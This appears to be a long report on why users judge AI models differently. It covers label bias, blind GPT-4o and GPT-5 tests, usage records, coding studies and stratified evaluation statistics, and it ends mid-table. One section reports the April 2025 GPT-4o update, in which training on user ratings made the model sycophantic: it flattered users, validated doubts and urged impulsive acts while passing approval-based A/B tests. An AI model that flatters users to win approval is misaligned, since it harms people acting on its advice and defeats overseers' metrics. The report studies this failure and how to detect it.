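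All three studies compared AI with human authors, whereas users arguing about Astra and Fable are comparing two AIs. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested brand names, but its judges were AI models (ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude). In one comparison, the score for Claude's text fell from 60% to 18% when it was labeled as Gemini's. AI judges in *The human-authorship halo* (2025) chose an AI's literary text about 50% of the time without labels, 37% with correct labels, and 61% when it was labeled as human-written. Evaluators should therefore hide names from AI judges too, but these results don't show how much a brand name affects people.

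### GPT-4o and GPT-5 without names

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and many users complained that the new model was cold and robotic. An anonymous developer then built a website where visitors chose between answers from the two models without being told which model wrote which. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5.

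These people chose both to take the test and to post their results. Someone who found that she preferred the model she had been attacking might well have kept quiet. The published results also don't separate visitors who had objected to the change from those who were just curious, so we can't tell how many objectors would have chosen GPT-5.

The test also removed some of the differences they were objecting to. The developer told both models to write short answers without formatting, because the models were otherwise too easy to tell apart. Someone who missed GPT-4o's long, warm answers wouldn't have found them on this site.

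Surge AI, which sells human evaluation, kept the usual formatting when it paid 490 people to hold 850 personal conversations, such as asking for advice or venting, without knowing which model was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. Surge AI calls this a "clear preference", but if the models were equally popular, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight, or more often if one person's conversations tend to have similar results.

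The evaluators were recruits, not people who had protested. They split nearly evenly, but the protesters could still have had a strong and genuine preference for GPT-4o, since a small group can feel strongly without affecting the average much. Both tests also used a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering, so they provide little evidence about the difficult work GPT-5 was supposed to improve. A better test would recruit people who had complained, let them bring their own prompts, and keep each model's normal style.

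### Disappointment and confirmation

High expectations can affect a rating in two opposite ways. A user may judge a model against the level she hoped for, so that a good model disappoints her. Or she may notice and remember the cases that fit what she already believed, so that high hopes raise her rating. A simple formula covers both:

rating = *Q* + *k* × (*E* − *Q*)

Here *Q* is the quality she would report with no expectations, *E* is the quality she expected, and *k* is negative for disappointment and positive for confirmation. The numbers below are invented.

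| Release | Quality | Expected | Rating with disappointment (*k* = −0.6) | Rating with confirmation (*k* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| New model, modest launch | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| New model, hyped launch | 70 | 90 | 58 | 80 |

After a hyped launch, two users may see identical answers from the new, better model and rate it differently. A disappointed user rates it below the old model, while a user looking for confirmation of the hype rates it far above.

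Expectations for GPT-5 were high. By the day before its release, Recall's *Predicted Model Performance* (2025) had collected 5.65 million predictions from about 106,000 users of its site, and 73% of the predictions favoured GPT-5 over the rival it was paired with. They did not measure how large an improvement people expected. Disappointment plausibly caused some of the complaints, though a fault in ChatGPT's routing also made the model look worse on launch day.

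The experiments support confirmation more. In Kosch's study, people who believed in the AI still gave higher ratings after using it. Kosch and colleagues suggest that people may have credited the AI when an easy puzzle followed a mistake, even though the order was random. But they also describe a video game experiment by Michalco and colleagues, in which good reviews raised players' ratings of games they enjoyed and lowered their ratings of games they didn't. Perhaps high expectations raise a product's ratings when it comes close to meeting them and lower its ratings when it falls far short.

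Disappointment in this sense predicts that people who expected more of a model will end up rating it lower than people who expected less of it. In Morabito's study, people given flattering descriptions of a model lowered their ratings after using it, but that isn't enough to show disappointment, because anyone who learns that a model is weaker than advertised would do the same.

The two mechanisms should also affect reports differently over time. Disappointment should fade as the user gets used to what the model can do and stops comparing it with the launch-day promises. Confirmation can keep an admirer and a critic disagreeing for months, because each goes on collecting examples that support their view. The developers in METR's study, for instance, still believed after months of work that AI had saved them time.

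An experimenter could distinguish between these two explanations by showing everyone the same five good and five bad results from one model, in different orders. If early impressions persist, people who see the good results first should finish with a higher opinion of the model. If people only compare the results with a fixed expectation, the order shouldn't matter.

### Attachment and the cost of switching

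Some people who wanted GPT-4o back missed its manner. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest and found signs of personal attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, in 27% of them. About 6% expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Posts under a protest hashtag come from unusually committed users, so these percentages don't apply to ChatGPT's users in general.

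*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on companion apps could explain the protest as grief at losing a familiar model, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". But preferring familiar behaviour isn't necessarily irrational. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that the change mainly disrupted some users' work, for example by breaking a workflow. Users also have to adapt their prompts to a replacement model and learn which parts of its work need checking.

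Suppose relearning takes 20 hours and the new model then saves ten minutes every working day. The user recovers those 20 hours after 120 working days, or nearly six months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a user who had to relearn each version would never recover the time. She could accurately say that the new model is better and that switching made her worse off.

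A model's manner can also be part of what a user wants from a product. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who said the earlier model had felt "like a friend of my heart", and an English-speaking user who said the new one struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. An evaluator can check the second complaint by giving both models the same problems, but the results can't disprove the first, which is about a relationship.

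A trial should help distinguish these reasons for preferring an old model. If users prefer it because switching takes effort, the preference should weaken after a few weeks of practice with the new one. If they prefer its manner, the preference should persist after practice and when the models' names are hidden, provided the test leaves the manner intact. If they prefer only the name, the preference should disappear as soon as they can't tell which model they are using.

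### What blinding can't remove

Hiding a model's name doesn't help if the user still recognises the model. In Surge AI's comparison, GPT-4o used emojis freely, while GPT-5 often ended with a similarly worded offer to do more. A daily user of either could have identified it within a few messages.

Even a little recognition can distort a close result. Suppose 20% of judges recognise GPT-4o and vote for it out of loyalty, while everyone else splits evenly. GPT-4o then wins 60% of the votes. An evaluator can check for recognition by asking judges to guess which model wrote each answer. With two models, the same 20% who recognise GPT-4o would raise the share of correct guesses from 50% to 60%. But a loyal user may guess that the answer she liked came from her favourite, so it is better to have a separate group of regular users do the guessing.

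Removing formatting and standardizing response length make models harder to recognize, but they also hide real differences that users care about. Hiding model names doesn't remove users' general beliefs about AI, including the optimism that Kloft's participants kept after reading a negative description.

Long agent tasks are even harder to blind. A developer who works with an agent for days will notice its speed, its cost, how it writes code and when it stops to ask questions. An evaluator can give the models neutral names and assign them to projects at random, but regular users may recognise them by the second day. The evaluator can also have other developers grade the code without knowing which model wrote it. The model's name then can't influence the grades directly, but it can still affect how the first developer works. If he expects a model to fail, he may stop it after an hour when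 he would have let a model he trusted finish the job, and the graders will see only the unfinished code.

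## What records of real use show about tasks and codebases

In most experiments on prompts and expectations, researchers choose the tasks. Companies that run AI services have records of the tasks users choose themselves, and those tasks differ greatly from one service to another.

### How much task mixes differ

In October 2026, OpenAI published figures on how people use their individual ChatGPT accounts, based on a million messages a month that a language model had sorted into topics. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports from these files that the largest category in September was practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health questions. Programming, mathematics and data analysis together made up less than 5%.

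Claude's users ask for far more code. For the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sampled a week of conversations from February. On Claude.ai, the company's chat site, 35% of the sampled conversations involved tasks from computer and mathematical occupations. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) instead sorted conversations by the main thing Claude produced, which was code or technical work in about a sixth of them.

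*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers the third large record, 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. According to a summary on the website Empirical Economics of AI, role-play accounted for 52% of the tokens processed by open-weight models, and programming for 15% to 20%.

| Record | Unit | Coding | Writing | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
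| ChatGPT, individual accounts, September 2026 | Messages | 4.6%, including maths and data analysis | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | Conversations, by occupation | 35% | – | – |
| Claude chat and Cowork (its agent for office work), spring 2026 | Conversations, by main output | About 17% | About 33% | 11% |
| Open-weight models on OpenRouter, 2025 | Tokens | 15–20% | – | – |

The rows use different units and categories. A conversation in which Claude explains a bug could count as computer work in March and as an explanation in June. Counting tokens instead of requests gives long requests more weight. On OpenRouter, the average programming prompt had more than 20,000 tokens. If 5% of a service's requests are programming requests of that length and the rest use 1,000 tokens each, programming accounts for 51% of the tokens.

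Even so, the gap between ChatGPT and Claude is probably real, since the lower of Claude's two figures is more than three times ChatGPT's. An upgrade that improved only coding would affect a much larger share of what Claude's users do, so the two groups could review it differently and both be accurate. Role-play's share of use varies even more between services. United Nations University reports that only 0.4% of ChatGPT messages in a 2025 study involved games or role-play. Open-weight models handled about 30% of OpenRouter's tokens, and role-play with those models alone made up roughly 16% of its total traffic.

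The tasks people use models for also change during the week. In Anthropic's June data, personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. In Claude Code, people worked less on server software and databases at weekends and more on games and automated trading. Someone who tries a new model on a Saturday may therefore test it on different tasks from someone who tries it on a Tuesday.

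These shares don't show how any individual user's messages divide among tasks. If 5% of messages concern programming, every user may ask about it occasionally, or a few users may ask about nothing else.

### Who the records leave out

OpenAI's sample excludes business accounts, people who don't let the company train on their data, and all use of Codex, its coding agent, so it probably underrepresents business and technical use (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026). The share of programming, maths and data analysis in the sample fell from 13.5% in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. OpenAI (2026) thinks technical work is probably moving to coding agents, so the fall doesn't show that its customers program less. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that Codex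 had largely replaced ChatGPT for work inside OpenAI.

Anthropic's records show a similar move from Claude.ai to the API. Claude Code also splits one job into many small API calls, which Anthropic's software labels as separate tasks, so one afternoon of programming can be counted as many tasks. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that most people who use AI never shop for a model in a marketplace.

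Only some of these users answer surveys, which adds another layer of selection. Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to the respondents' use of Claude. About 30% of the respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. A survey can therefore include many managers but provide little evidence about how well Claude does management tasks.

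Researchers outside the companies have less evidence. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) points out that they can read the companies' own analyses or use public datasets, which overrepresent casual use.

### Votes inside the code editor

People do different tasks in different settings, which can change which model they prefer. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from programmers as they worked. A free add-on for the editor Visual Studio Code showed them two models' suggestions for the next piece of code, one above the other in random order. Programmers could accept either with a keystroke, which counted as a vote, or keep typing. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

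These programmers' work was little like the tasks in many coding benchmarks, which pose self-contained problems in Python. They used 103 programming languages, and only 18% of their tasks were the algorithm puzzles that such benchmarks favour. Usually, the model had to fill a gap in existing code. On Chatbot Arena (now Arena), only 2.6% of coding prompts asked for this, and only 40% contained any code.

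The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general one. Its correlations with three fixed coding benchmarks were between −0.15 and 0.10. Chi and colleagues conclude that votes probably capture something the benchmarks miss. That is plausible, but ten models are too few to settle it. The 95% interval is roughly 0 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.62 and −0.6 to 0.7 for a correlation of 0.10.

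The researchers also split the votes to see what changed the win rates. They counted a change of more than 16.6 percentage points as substantial.

| Comparison | Pairs of models with a substantial change, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Front-end and back-end work against algorithm problems | 14 |
| Longest fifth of contexts against shortest fifth | 8 |
| Filling a gap against continuing the code | 7 |
| Other languages against Python | 3 |

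The type of task seems to matter most and the language least. But an average pair of models had fewer than 50 votes on algorithm problems, so some changes of this size would occur by chance. The language comparison used all the votes, so its results are less likely to be due to chance. Even a substantial change may not reverse the order of two models.

The models' performance depended on the software around them as well as on the task. Chat models learn to write from beginning to end, and most were bad at filling gaps in code. The researchers let them repeat some of the surrounding code and then deleted the repetition automatically. On a separate test, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 56% to 73% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7% to 49%. A developer using an add-on that lacked this step could have concluded that Llama was useless for filling gaps.

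Copilot Arena waited for both suggestions before showing either, so faster models gained no advantage. In an ordinary editor, speed could easily decide which suggestion a programmer keeps. The study also dates from when programmers mainly used AI for autocomplete. Arena's newer ranking of coding agents is closer to how many programmers work now and, like Copilot Arena's ranking, differs from the chat ranking.

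### New and old codebases

Two programmers can do the same kind of task in very different codebases. The largest body of evidence on this comes from a Stanford research group that has collected the version histories of more than 100,000 software engineers at over 600 companies. Most of the code is private. Counting changes or lines of code would reward clutter, so the group trained a model to score each change as a panel of 10 to 15 experts would. According to the group's slides, the model's scores have a correlation of more than 0.85 with the experts' judgments.

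*Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025) gave estimates by task complexity and project age, using 136 teams at 27 companies. *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025) added figures by language.

| Setting | Gain from AI on simple tasks | Gain from AI on complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | 30–40% | 10–15% |
| Existing codebases | 15–20% | 0–10% |
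| Popular languages, such as Python and Java | 20–25% | 10–15% |
| Rare languages, such as COBOL and Haskell | 0–5% | −5% to 5% |

A developer starting a small Python project and one repairing an old COBOL system could therefore give opposite accounts of AI, and both could be right. Denisov-Blanch calls the figures "orientative guidelines", and they deserve no more weight than that. Unlike in the randomised trials, AI use was not assigned at random here, so teams that gained more may have differed in other ways. The data on task complexity and project age also stop in early 2025. Today's agents can do much more, so the gains in every cell have probably changed. The ranking of the cells may have changed less, though these data can't confirm it.

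The group also drew a curve in which the gain falls steeply as a codebase grows from a thousand lines to ten million. Denisov-Blanch labels the curve illustrative, so it is a hypothesis rather than a measurement.

Reports also depend on what developers count as output. After one company adopted AI, pull requests rose by 14%, but rework (changes to recently written code) rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, code quality fell by 9%, and useful output rose by only 1%. A manager counting pull requests would have called the tool a success, while a colleague who had to fix the code might have wanted to stop using it. A study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, described by MIT Sloan, found that AI tools work well in the early stages of development, such as writing code. A release also has to go through review and merging, where people can still be the bottleneck.

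Developers' own estimates are a poor substitute for such records. The Stanford group asked 43 engineers to rank their productivity against other engineers', and their estimates missed their measured rank by about 30 percentile points on average. Random guesses would miss by about 33 if the measured ranks were evenly spread. Some of the error may come from how the group measured productivity rather than from the engineers' judgment.

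### Why the codebase might matter

There are at least four plausible reasons why AI helps more in some codebases than in others.

Models are trained on public code, which shows popular languages and libraries used in thousands of ways but may contain no examples of a company's internal framework. The figures for rare languages fit this explanation, but COBOL programs also tend to be old and complicated, which would make them hard even for a model trained on plenty of COBOL.

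The model may also lack information it needs. An agent sees only the files its harness provides, and in a large system the relevant line could be in more places. Giving the model everything may not solve the problem. Denisov-Blanch cites NoLiMa, a test of whether models can find information in a long text when the question doesn't repeat its wording. One model that could accept two million tokens saw its score fall from about 90% to 50% as the text grew to only 32,000 tokens. But the models in that test are old, and newer ones may do much better.

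Some information isn't in the files, such as the unwritten rule about older data that caused the model to make a mistake in METR's first trial. A new project has few such rules, and its author can invent them as she works.

Weak tests are a fourth possible explanation. An agent with good tests can run them, find its mistakes and try again. Without them, it may hand over code that looks finished, and the developer discovers the mistakes later. If weak tests are the main problem, output should rise quickly after a team adopts AI and rework should rise later, much as at the company above. But the other three explanations could produce the same pattern.

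Comparing a model's scores on public and private repositories can't isolate the effect of familiarity, because private repositories may also be larger, worse documented or more weakly tested. Changing one thing at a time in the same codebase would be more informative. An evaluator could write down the conventions and see whether the agent improves, then improve the tests and check again. To test familiarity, she could rename and rearrange the code in a well-known public project without changing what it does. If the model had relied on having seen the original, its score should fall.

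All four reasons explain why one developer finds AI more useful than another does, but not necessarily why the two prefer different models. If every model is worse at COBOL by the same amount, the best model for Python is also the best for COBOL. This may be why language had a large effect on the gains Stanford measured but little effect on the win rates in Copilot Arena, although Copilot Arena's comparison treated all languages other than Python as one group.

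### What users' choices hide

Comparing how often each model succeeds in the records does not reliably settle such questions, because users decide which model gets which task. Among paying users of Claude.ai in February, 55% of computer and mathematical tasks went to Opus, Anthropic's strongest widely used class of model at the time, compared with 45% of educational tasks. For every extra $10 an hour that a task would earn a human worker, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points among these users and by 2.8 points among API customers.

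If those better-paid tasks are also harder, Opus will look worse in the records than it is, like the new model that the front-end user in the first example saved for her hardest jobs. A simple comparison of Opus with Sonnet would also partly compare harnesses, because in the June data Opus served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations.

How well analysts can compare similar tasks depends on how much detail the records give about them. One request labelled "debugging" may take five minutes and another five days. Labels also can't reveal the tasks that people keep out of the data, as developers did in METR's second trial.

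Anthropic faced a similar problem when it compared new users with people who had signed up at least six months earlier. Claude judged the longer-standing users' conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and 4 when it also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use. Perhaps people learn to use Claude better, but those who get poor results also tend to leave, as Anthropic acknowledges.

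An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Of 100 new users, 50 work in a way that suits the model and succeed 80% of the time, while the other 50 succeed 50% of the time, so the average is 65%. Over six months, 10 of the first group and 30 of the second give up. The remaining 60 average 70%, 5 points more than the new users, even though nobody has learned anything.

How much people use a model is an even less direct sign of its quality. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) covers business customers' use of the company's large reasoning models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that requests to these models per active user grew 3.5-fold between April and November, while requests to all models grew 1.4-fold. Use tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved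 more on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, but the correlation across the 19 departments was only 0.34, with a rough 95% interval of −0.1 to 0.7. Price, habit, usage limits and the default setting can affect use without any change in the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can remove the effect of users choosing their own model by assigning models at random, which is called an A/B test. OpenAI did this before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. It compared how often people gave each version a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which answers they preferred side by side, and how they used the product. The small group who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the company's fixed tests generally looked good too.

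Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impressions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on April 24 and 25, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the model was clearly too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

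The likely cause also helps explain why the A/B test did not reveal the problem. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery. It then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice is good. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

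Random assignment gave a fair comparison of how much people liked the two versions in the moment, but that was the wrong thing to compare. People who liked the flattery really did enjoy it, but someone who quits a job on a chatbot's encouragement may take months to regret it.

Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust test results over its testers' judgment. But the testers hadn't identified the fault either, and a vague unease is hard to act on. OpenAI could have investigated it by giving both versions of the model bad plans and angry messages and counting how often each agreed with the user. Its launch checks didn't include such a test at the time. It later began adding one and promised to hold back a model based on testers' judgments even when the A/B results look good.

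## Estimating quality separately for each kind of use

Evaluators are less likely to measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, if they write down the decision they face before collecting any data. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Name the decision, and the people and tasks it concerns.
2. Divide the tasks or people into strata before seeing any results.
3. Collect enough data in every stratum.
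4. Estimate how the models compare in each stratum.
5. Check the estimates against data that played no part in producing them.
6. Report the result for each stratum, along with any weighted total and its weights.

### Choosing the strata

Suppose a web agency and a bank are each choosing between two coding models, A and B, and have their developers compare the models' work without knowing which model produced it. "Which model should our developers use by default for the work they do now?" is a better question than "Which model is better?", which is too vague to test because it doesn't specify whose tasks count.

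Evaluators should define strata by things they know before any model attempts the task, such as the type of task, the size of the codebase or the user's experience. They can't use "tasks that model A did badly on" as a stratum, because it depends on the results. Strata should also reflect differences that probably affect how the models compare. In Copilot Arena, win rates changed more with the type of task than with the programming language, so the type of task is a sensible place to start.

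Narrow strata are more informative but contain less data. Jung and colleagues tried dividing Arena's prompts into 100 to 600 clusters. Smaller clusters had more specific subjects, but the chance that two models' score ranges would overlap rose almost in proportion to the number of clusters. They chose 400 as a compromise.

The evaluator also needs some data on every model in every stratum. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examines a benchmark of web tasks in which one of the four agents, running on Llama, never attempted one of the four groups of tasks. Reweighting the results can't show how that agent would have done on those tasks. The evaluator has to run the missing tasks or limit the comparison to the other three groups.

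Evaluators should choose strata before seeing the results, because someone who divides the results afterwards can often find a division that favours a particular model. Choosing prompts afterwards has a similar effect. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it, and found that the ranking changed when one model was given its best prompt and the others kept their defaults. A developer could cause this in good faith by reporting results from the prompt that worked best during development.

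### How many votes a stratum needs

Differences between models are often small. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared models' marketing ideas, estimated that the top model would beat the lowest-ranked one only about 61% of the time. An evaluator comparing two good models may therefore need to detect win rates of around 55%.

If A's true win rate is *p*, the number of votes needed to tell it from 50% is roughly

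*n* = [0.98 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))]² / (*p* − 0.5)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equal.

| A's true win rate | Votes in one stratum | Votes in 20 strata |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 98,000 |
| 55% | 780 | 15,600 |
| 60% | 190 | 3,900 |
| 65% | 85 | 1,700 |

These figures are for a single pair of models, and ten models make 45 pairs. A Bradley–Terry model reduces the total because it also uses indirect comparisons, but the total is still high.

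Relying on users to supply enough votes for one kind of use takes even more votes overall. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* reports that only 0.6% of Arena's prompts concern SQL, a language for querying databases, and that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Arena would therefore have to collect between 500,000 and 830,000 votes in total. An evaluator who writes the SQL tasks herself needs far fewer votes, but her tasks may not resemble what users ask.

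*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a way to save runs by ending tests on tasks where a model behaves consistently and using the remaining runs on tasks where its results vary. The evaluator should fix the stopping rule in advance. Someone who repeats an ordinary significance test after every vote, and stops as soon as it finds a difference, will get false alarms much more than 5% of the time.

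Testing many strata also produces false alarms. If A and B are equally good in all 20, the chance that at least one stratum shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction is to require significance at 5%/20, or 0.25%, in each stratum. That raises the number of votes needed to about 1,490 per stratum, or nearly 30,000 altogether. A bank that has said in advance that it cares only about maintenance can skip the correction and needs only 780 votes.

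Correcting for multiple comparisons can remove every apparent winner. Huang compared the top ten submissions on SWE-bench Verified, weighting its 12 software projects equally and requiring a lead of at least 2 points that was unlikely to be due to chance. Only five of the 45 pairs had a clear winner when tested one at a time, and none did after the correction. The benchmark has just 500 tasks and the top ten had similar scores, so this doesn't mean the leaders are no better than submissions far below them.

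All these calculations assume that votes are independent, which they aren't if the same people vote repeatedly. If each person casts *m* votes and any two of one person's votes have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* votes are worth only

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With 78 people casting ten votes each and a correlation of 0.2, 780 votes are worth about 280. An evaluator can allow for this by adding a term for each person to the statistical model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with five laboratory tasks, did so for participants' skill. The researchers chose their final model by testing how well the candidates predicted results left out of the fit. It included participants' skill and also shared information between the five tasks.

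### Partial pooling

Sharing information in this way is called partial pooling. It is useful when a stratum has too few votes to give a reliable answer by itself, but may differ from the overall result. The estimate is a weighted average of the two:

estimate = *w* × (stratum's own win rate) + (1 − *w*) × (overall win rate)

*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

Here *τ* is the typical true difference between a stratum's rate and the overall rate, and *s* is the standard error of the stratum's rate.

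Suppose A wins 65% of 40 votes on database work and 52% of votes overall, and that its true win rate varies across strata with a standard deviation of about 5 points. With 40 votes, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 40), or 7.9 points. The database result gets a weight of 5² / (5² + 7.9²), or 0.29, which gives an estimate of about 56%. The estimate is closer to the overall rate because a stratum truly 13 points above average would be very unusual, whereas luck can easily add 8 points to a result from 40 votes. The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 64%, so B could still be the better model for database work.

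The estimate moves towards 65% if there are more votes or if strata differ more:

| Votes in the stratum | Strata vary by 2 points | By 5 points | By 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| 400 | 57% | 62% | 64% |
| 4,000 | 63% | 65% | 65% |

The evaluator can estimate *τ* by removing the variation expected by chance from the observed variation in win rates. If the win rates of 20 strata with 40 votes each have a standard deviation of 9.4 points, and chance alone would produce 7.9, the estimate of *τ* is √(9.4² − 7.9²), or about 5 points. With only three or four strata, the estimate is very rough.

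Gârbacea and colleagues computed a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each of 115 users, and most of these correlated weakly with the overall ranking (66 had correlations below 0.1). Partial pooling would have helped by keeping each user's ranking close to the overall one unless there were enough votes to justify a difference. Petrova and colleagues used partial pooling for demographic groups in HUMAINE.

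But pooling understates real exceptions. If A truly wins 65% of database comparisons, an evaluator with 40 votes will typically estimate about 56% after pooling. Pooling reduces the average error across all strata, but the database team may get worse advice. One remedy is to pool only similar work. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shares information between subdomains of the same domain, but not between domains. Another is to collect more votes wherever the raw and pooled estimates are far apart.

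If A's true win rate on database work is 56%, the raw figure of 65% is off by 9 points. Assuming that the models are equal would be off by 6, and using the overall rate of 52% would be off by only 4. To test whether pooling helped, an evaluator can set aside a fifth of the votes and check whether the raw, pooled or overall estimates predict them best. If the overall rate predicts them as well as the others, there is no evidence that dividing the data was worthwhile. All of one person's votes should go on the same side of the split, because otherwise an estimate could score well just by reflecting that person's habits.

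### Reweighting for two organisations

The agency and the bank can use the same estimates for each stratum but weight them by their own mix of work, which is called post-stratification. Each win rate in the table comes from 780 independent votes.

| Stratum | A's win rate against B | Share of agency's work | Share of bank's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 58% | 60% | 10% |
| Maintenance | 46% | 20% | 70% |
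| Documentation | 52% | 20% | 20% |
| Weighted total | – | 54.4% | 48.4% |

For the agency, the total is 0.6 × 58 + 0.2 × 46 + 0.2 × 52, or 54.4%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 57%, so the agency should choose A. The bank's interval is 46% to 51%, which favours B but not conclusively, so the bank could reasonably choose the cheaper model. If its developers can easily switch between models, the totals matter less, and they could use A for new features and B for maintenance.

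The weights should match the decision. If maintenance makes up 20% of the agency's jobs but half of its developers' hours, weighting by hours may be better. With 35% of hours on new features and 15% on documentation, A's total falls to 51.1%, which is too close to 50% to tell which model is better.

The agency may not know its future mix of work very well. Huang suggests calculating the smallest change in the weights that would remove a model's lead. Each percentage point of work that moves from new features to maintenance lowers A's total by 0.12 points, so 37% of the agency's work would have to move to eliminate the 4.4-point lead. The agency can probably tell whether a shift that large is likely.

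In Huang's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, reweighting changed the order of two real systems. A submission using Claude 4.5 Opus solved 79.2% of the tasks, and one using ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code solved 78.8%. With each project weighted equally, their scores were 76.8% and 78.0%. Both intervals were around 15 points wide, so neither order is reliable. Across all 134 submissions, reweighting changed a score by at most 12 points.

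Reweighting corrects for the amount of each kind of work, but not for differences within a kind. If the maintenance votes came from small Python projects and the bank maintains old COBOL, weighting maintenance at 70% makes the total look relevant to the bank when it isn't. The bank would need votes on work like its own.

### Predicting a ranking from the prompt

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* predicts a separate ranking for each prompt instead of using fixed strata. The researchers took small language models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters and replaced the final layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that produces a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 AI models. As in Arena's own ranking, the difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that one model beats the other, but here the scores change with the prompt. The researchers trained the modified models on up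 to 1.5 million Arena votes, adjusting them to make the recorded votes more probable. A vote on one SQL question also affects the predictions for similar questions, so the method does something like partial pooling without anyone having to define an SQL category.

Once the software is trained, a company can get its own ranking by supplying its prompts, without collecting any votes. The software predicts the win rate for every pair of models on each prompt, averages these rates across the prompts, and fits a single Bradley–Terry ranking to the averages. If model A is predicted to beat model B 90% of the time on one prompt and 40% on another, its average win rate is 65%, whereas averaging the models' underlying scores would imply 71%.

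For two test categories, Chinese and mathematics, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to get close to the ranking that thousands of votes produced. The researchers also used the predictions to send each prompt to whichever of 34 models should do best. They entered four versions of this router in Arena in January 2025, and all four beat the best single model. The top version led that model by 25 points, which implies a win rate of about 54%. When each system was scored on its weakest category, the lead was 51 points, or a win rate of about 57%. The researchers think luck helped the top version, so its real advantage is probably somewhat smaller.

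These predictions reflect the preferences of Arena's voters, so they may be a poor guide for a company with different standards. But they can also help identify models that answer correctly. On LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, the largest version of the router scored higher than any single model it could choose from. A bigger limitation for buyers is that the software can't score a new model until people have voted on it. It was also trained on chat prompts, so it may not predict how well an agent will do on a week-long job.

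### Putting intervals on the ranks

A predicted ranking for one prompt can look precise even when there is little evidence behind it. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) therefore calculates a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's score for a prompt is a basic score plus an adjustment for each feature of the prompt, such as whether it involves code. The paper estimates the differences between models' scores, with intervals widened to account for making many comparisons at once. If the interval for the difference between two models' scores includes zero, their order is unresolved.

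A model's range of possible ranks comes from counting the models that are clearly better or clearly worse than it. If two of the other nine models are clearly better and three are clearly worse, its rank is from third to seventh. The table shows the estimated ranks, with 95% intervals, of four of the ten models for prompts that have just one of Arena's tags.

| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Maths |
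|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–1) | 2 (1–7) |
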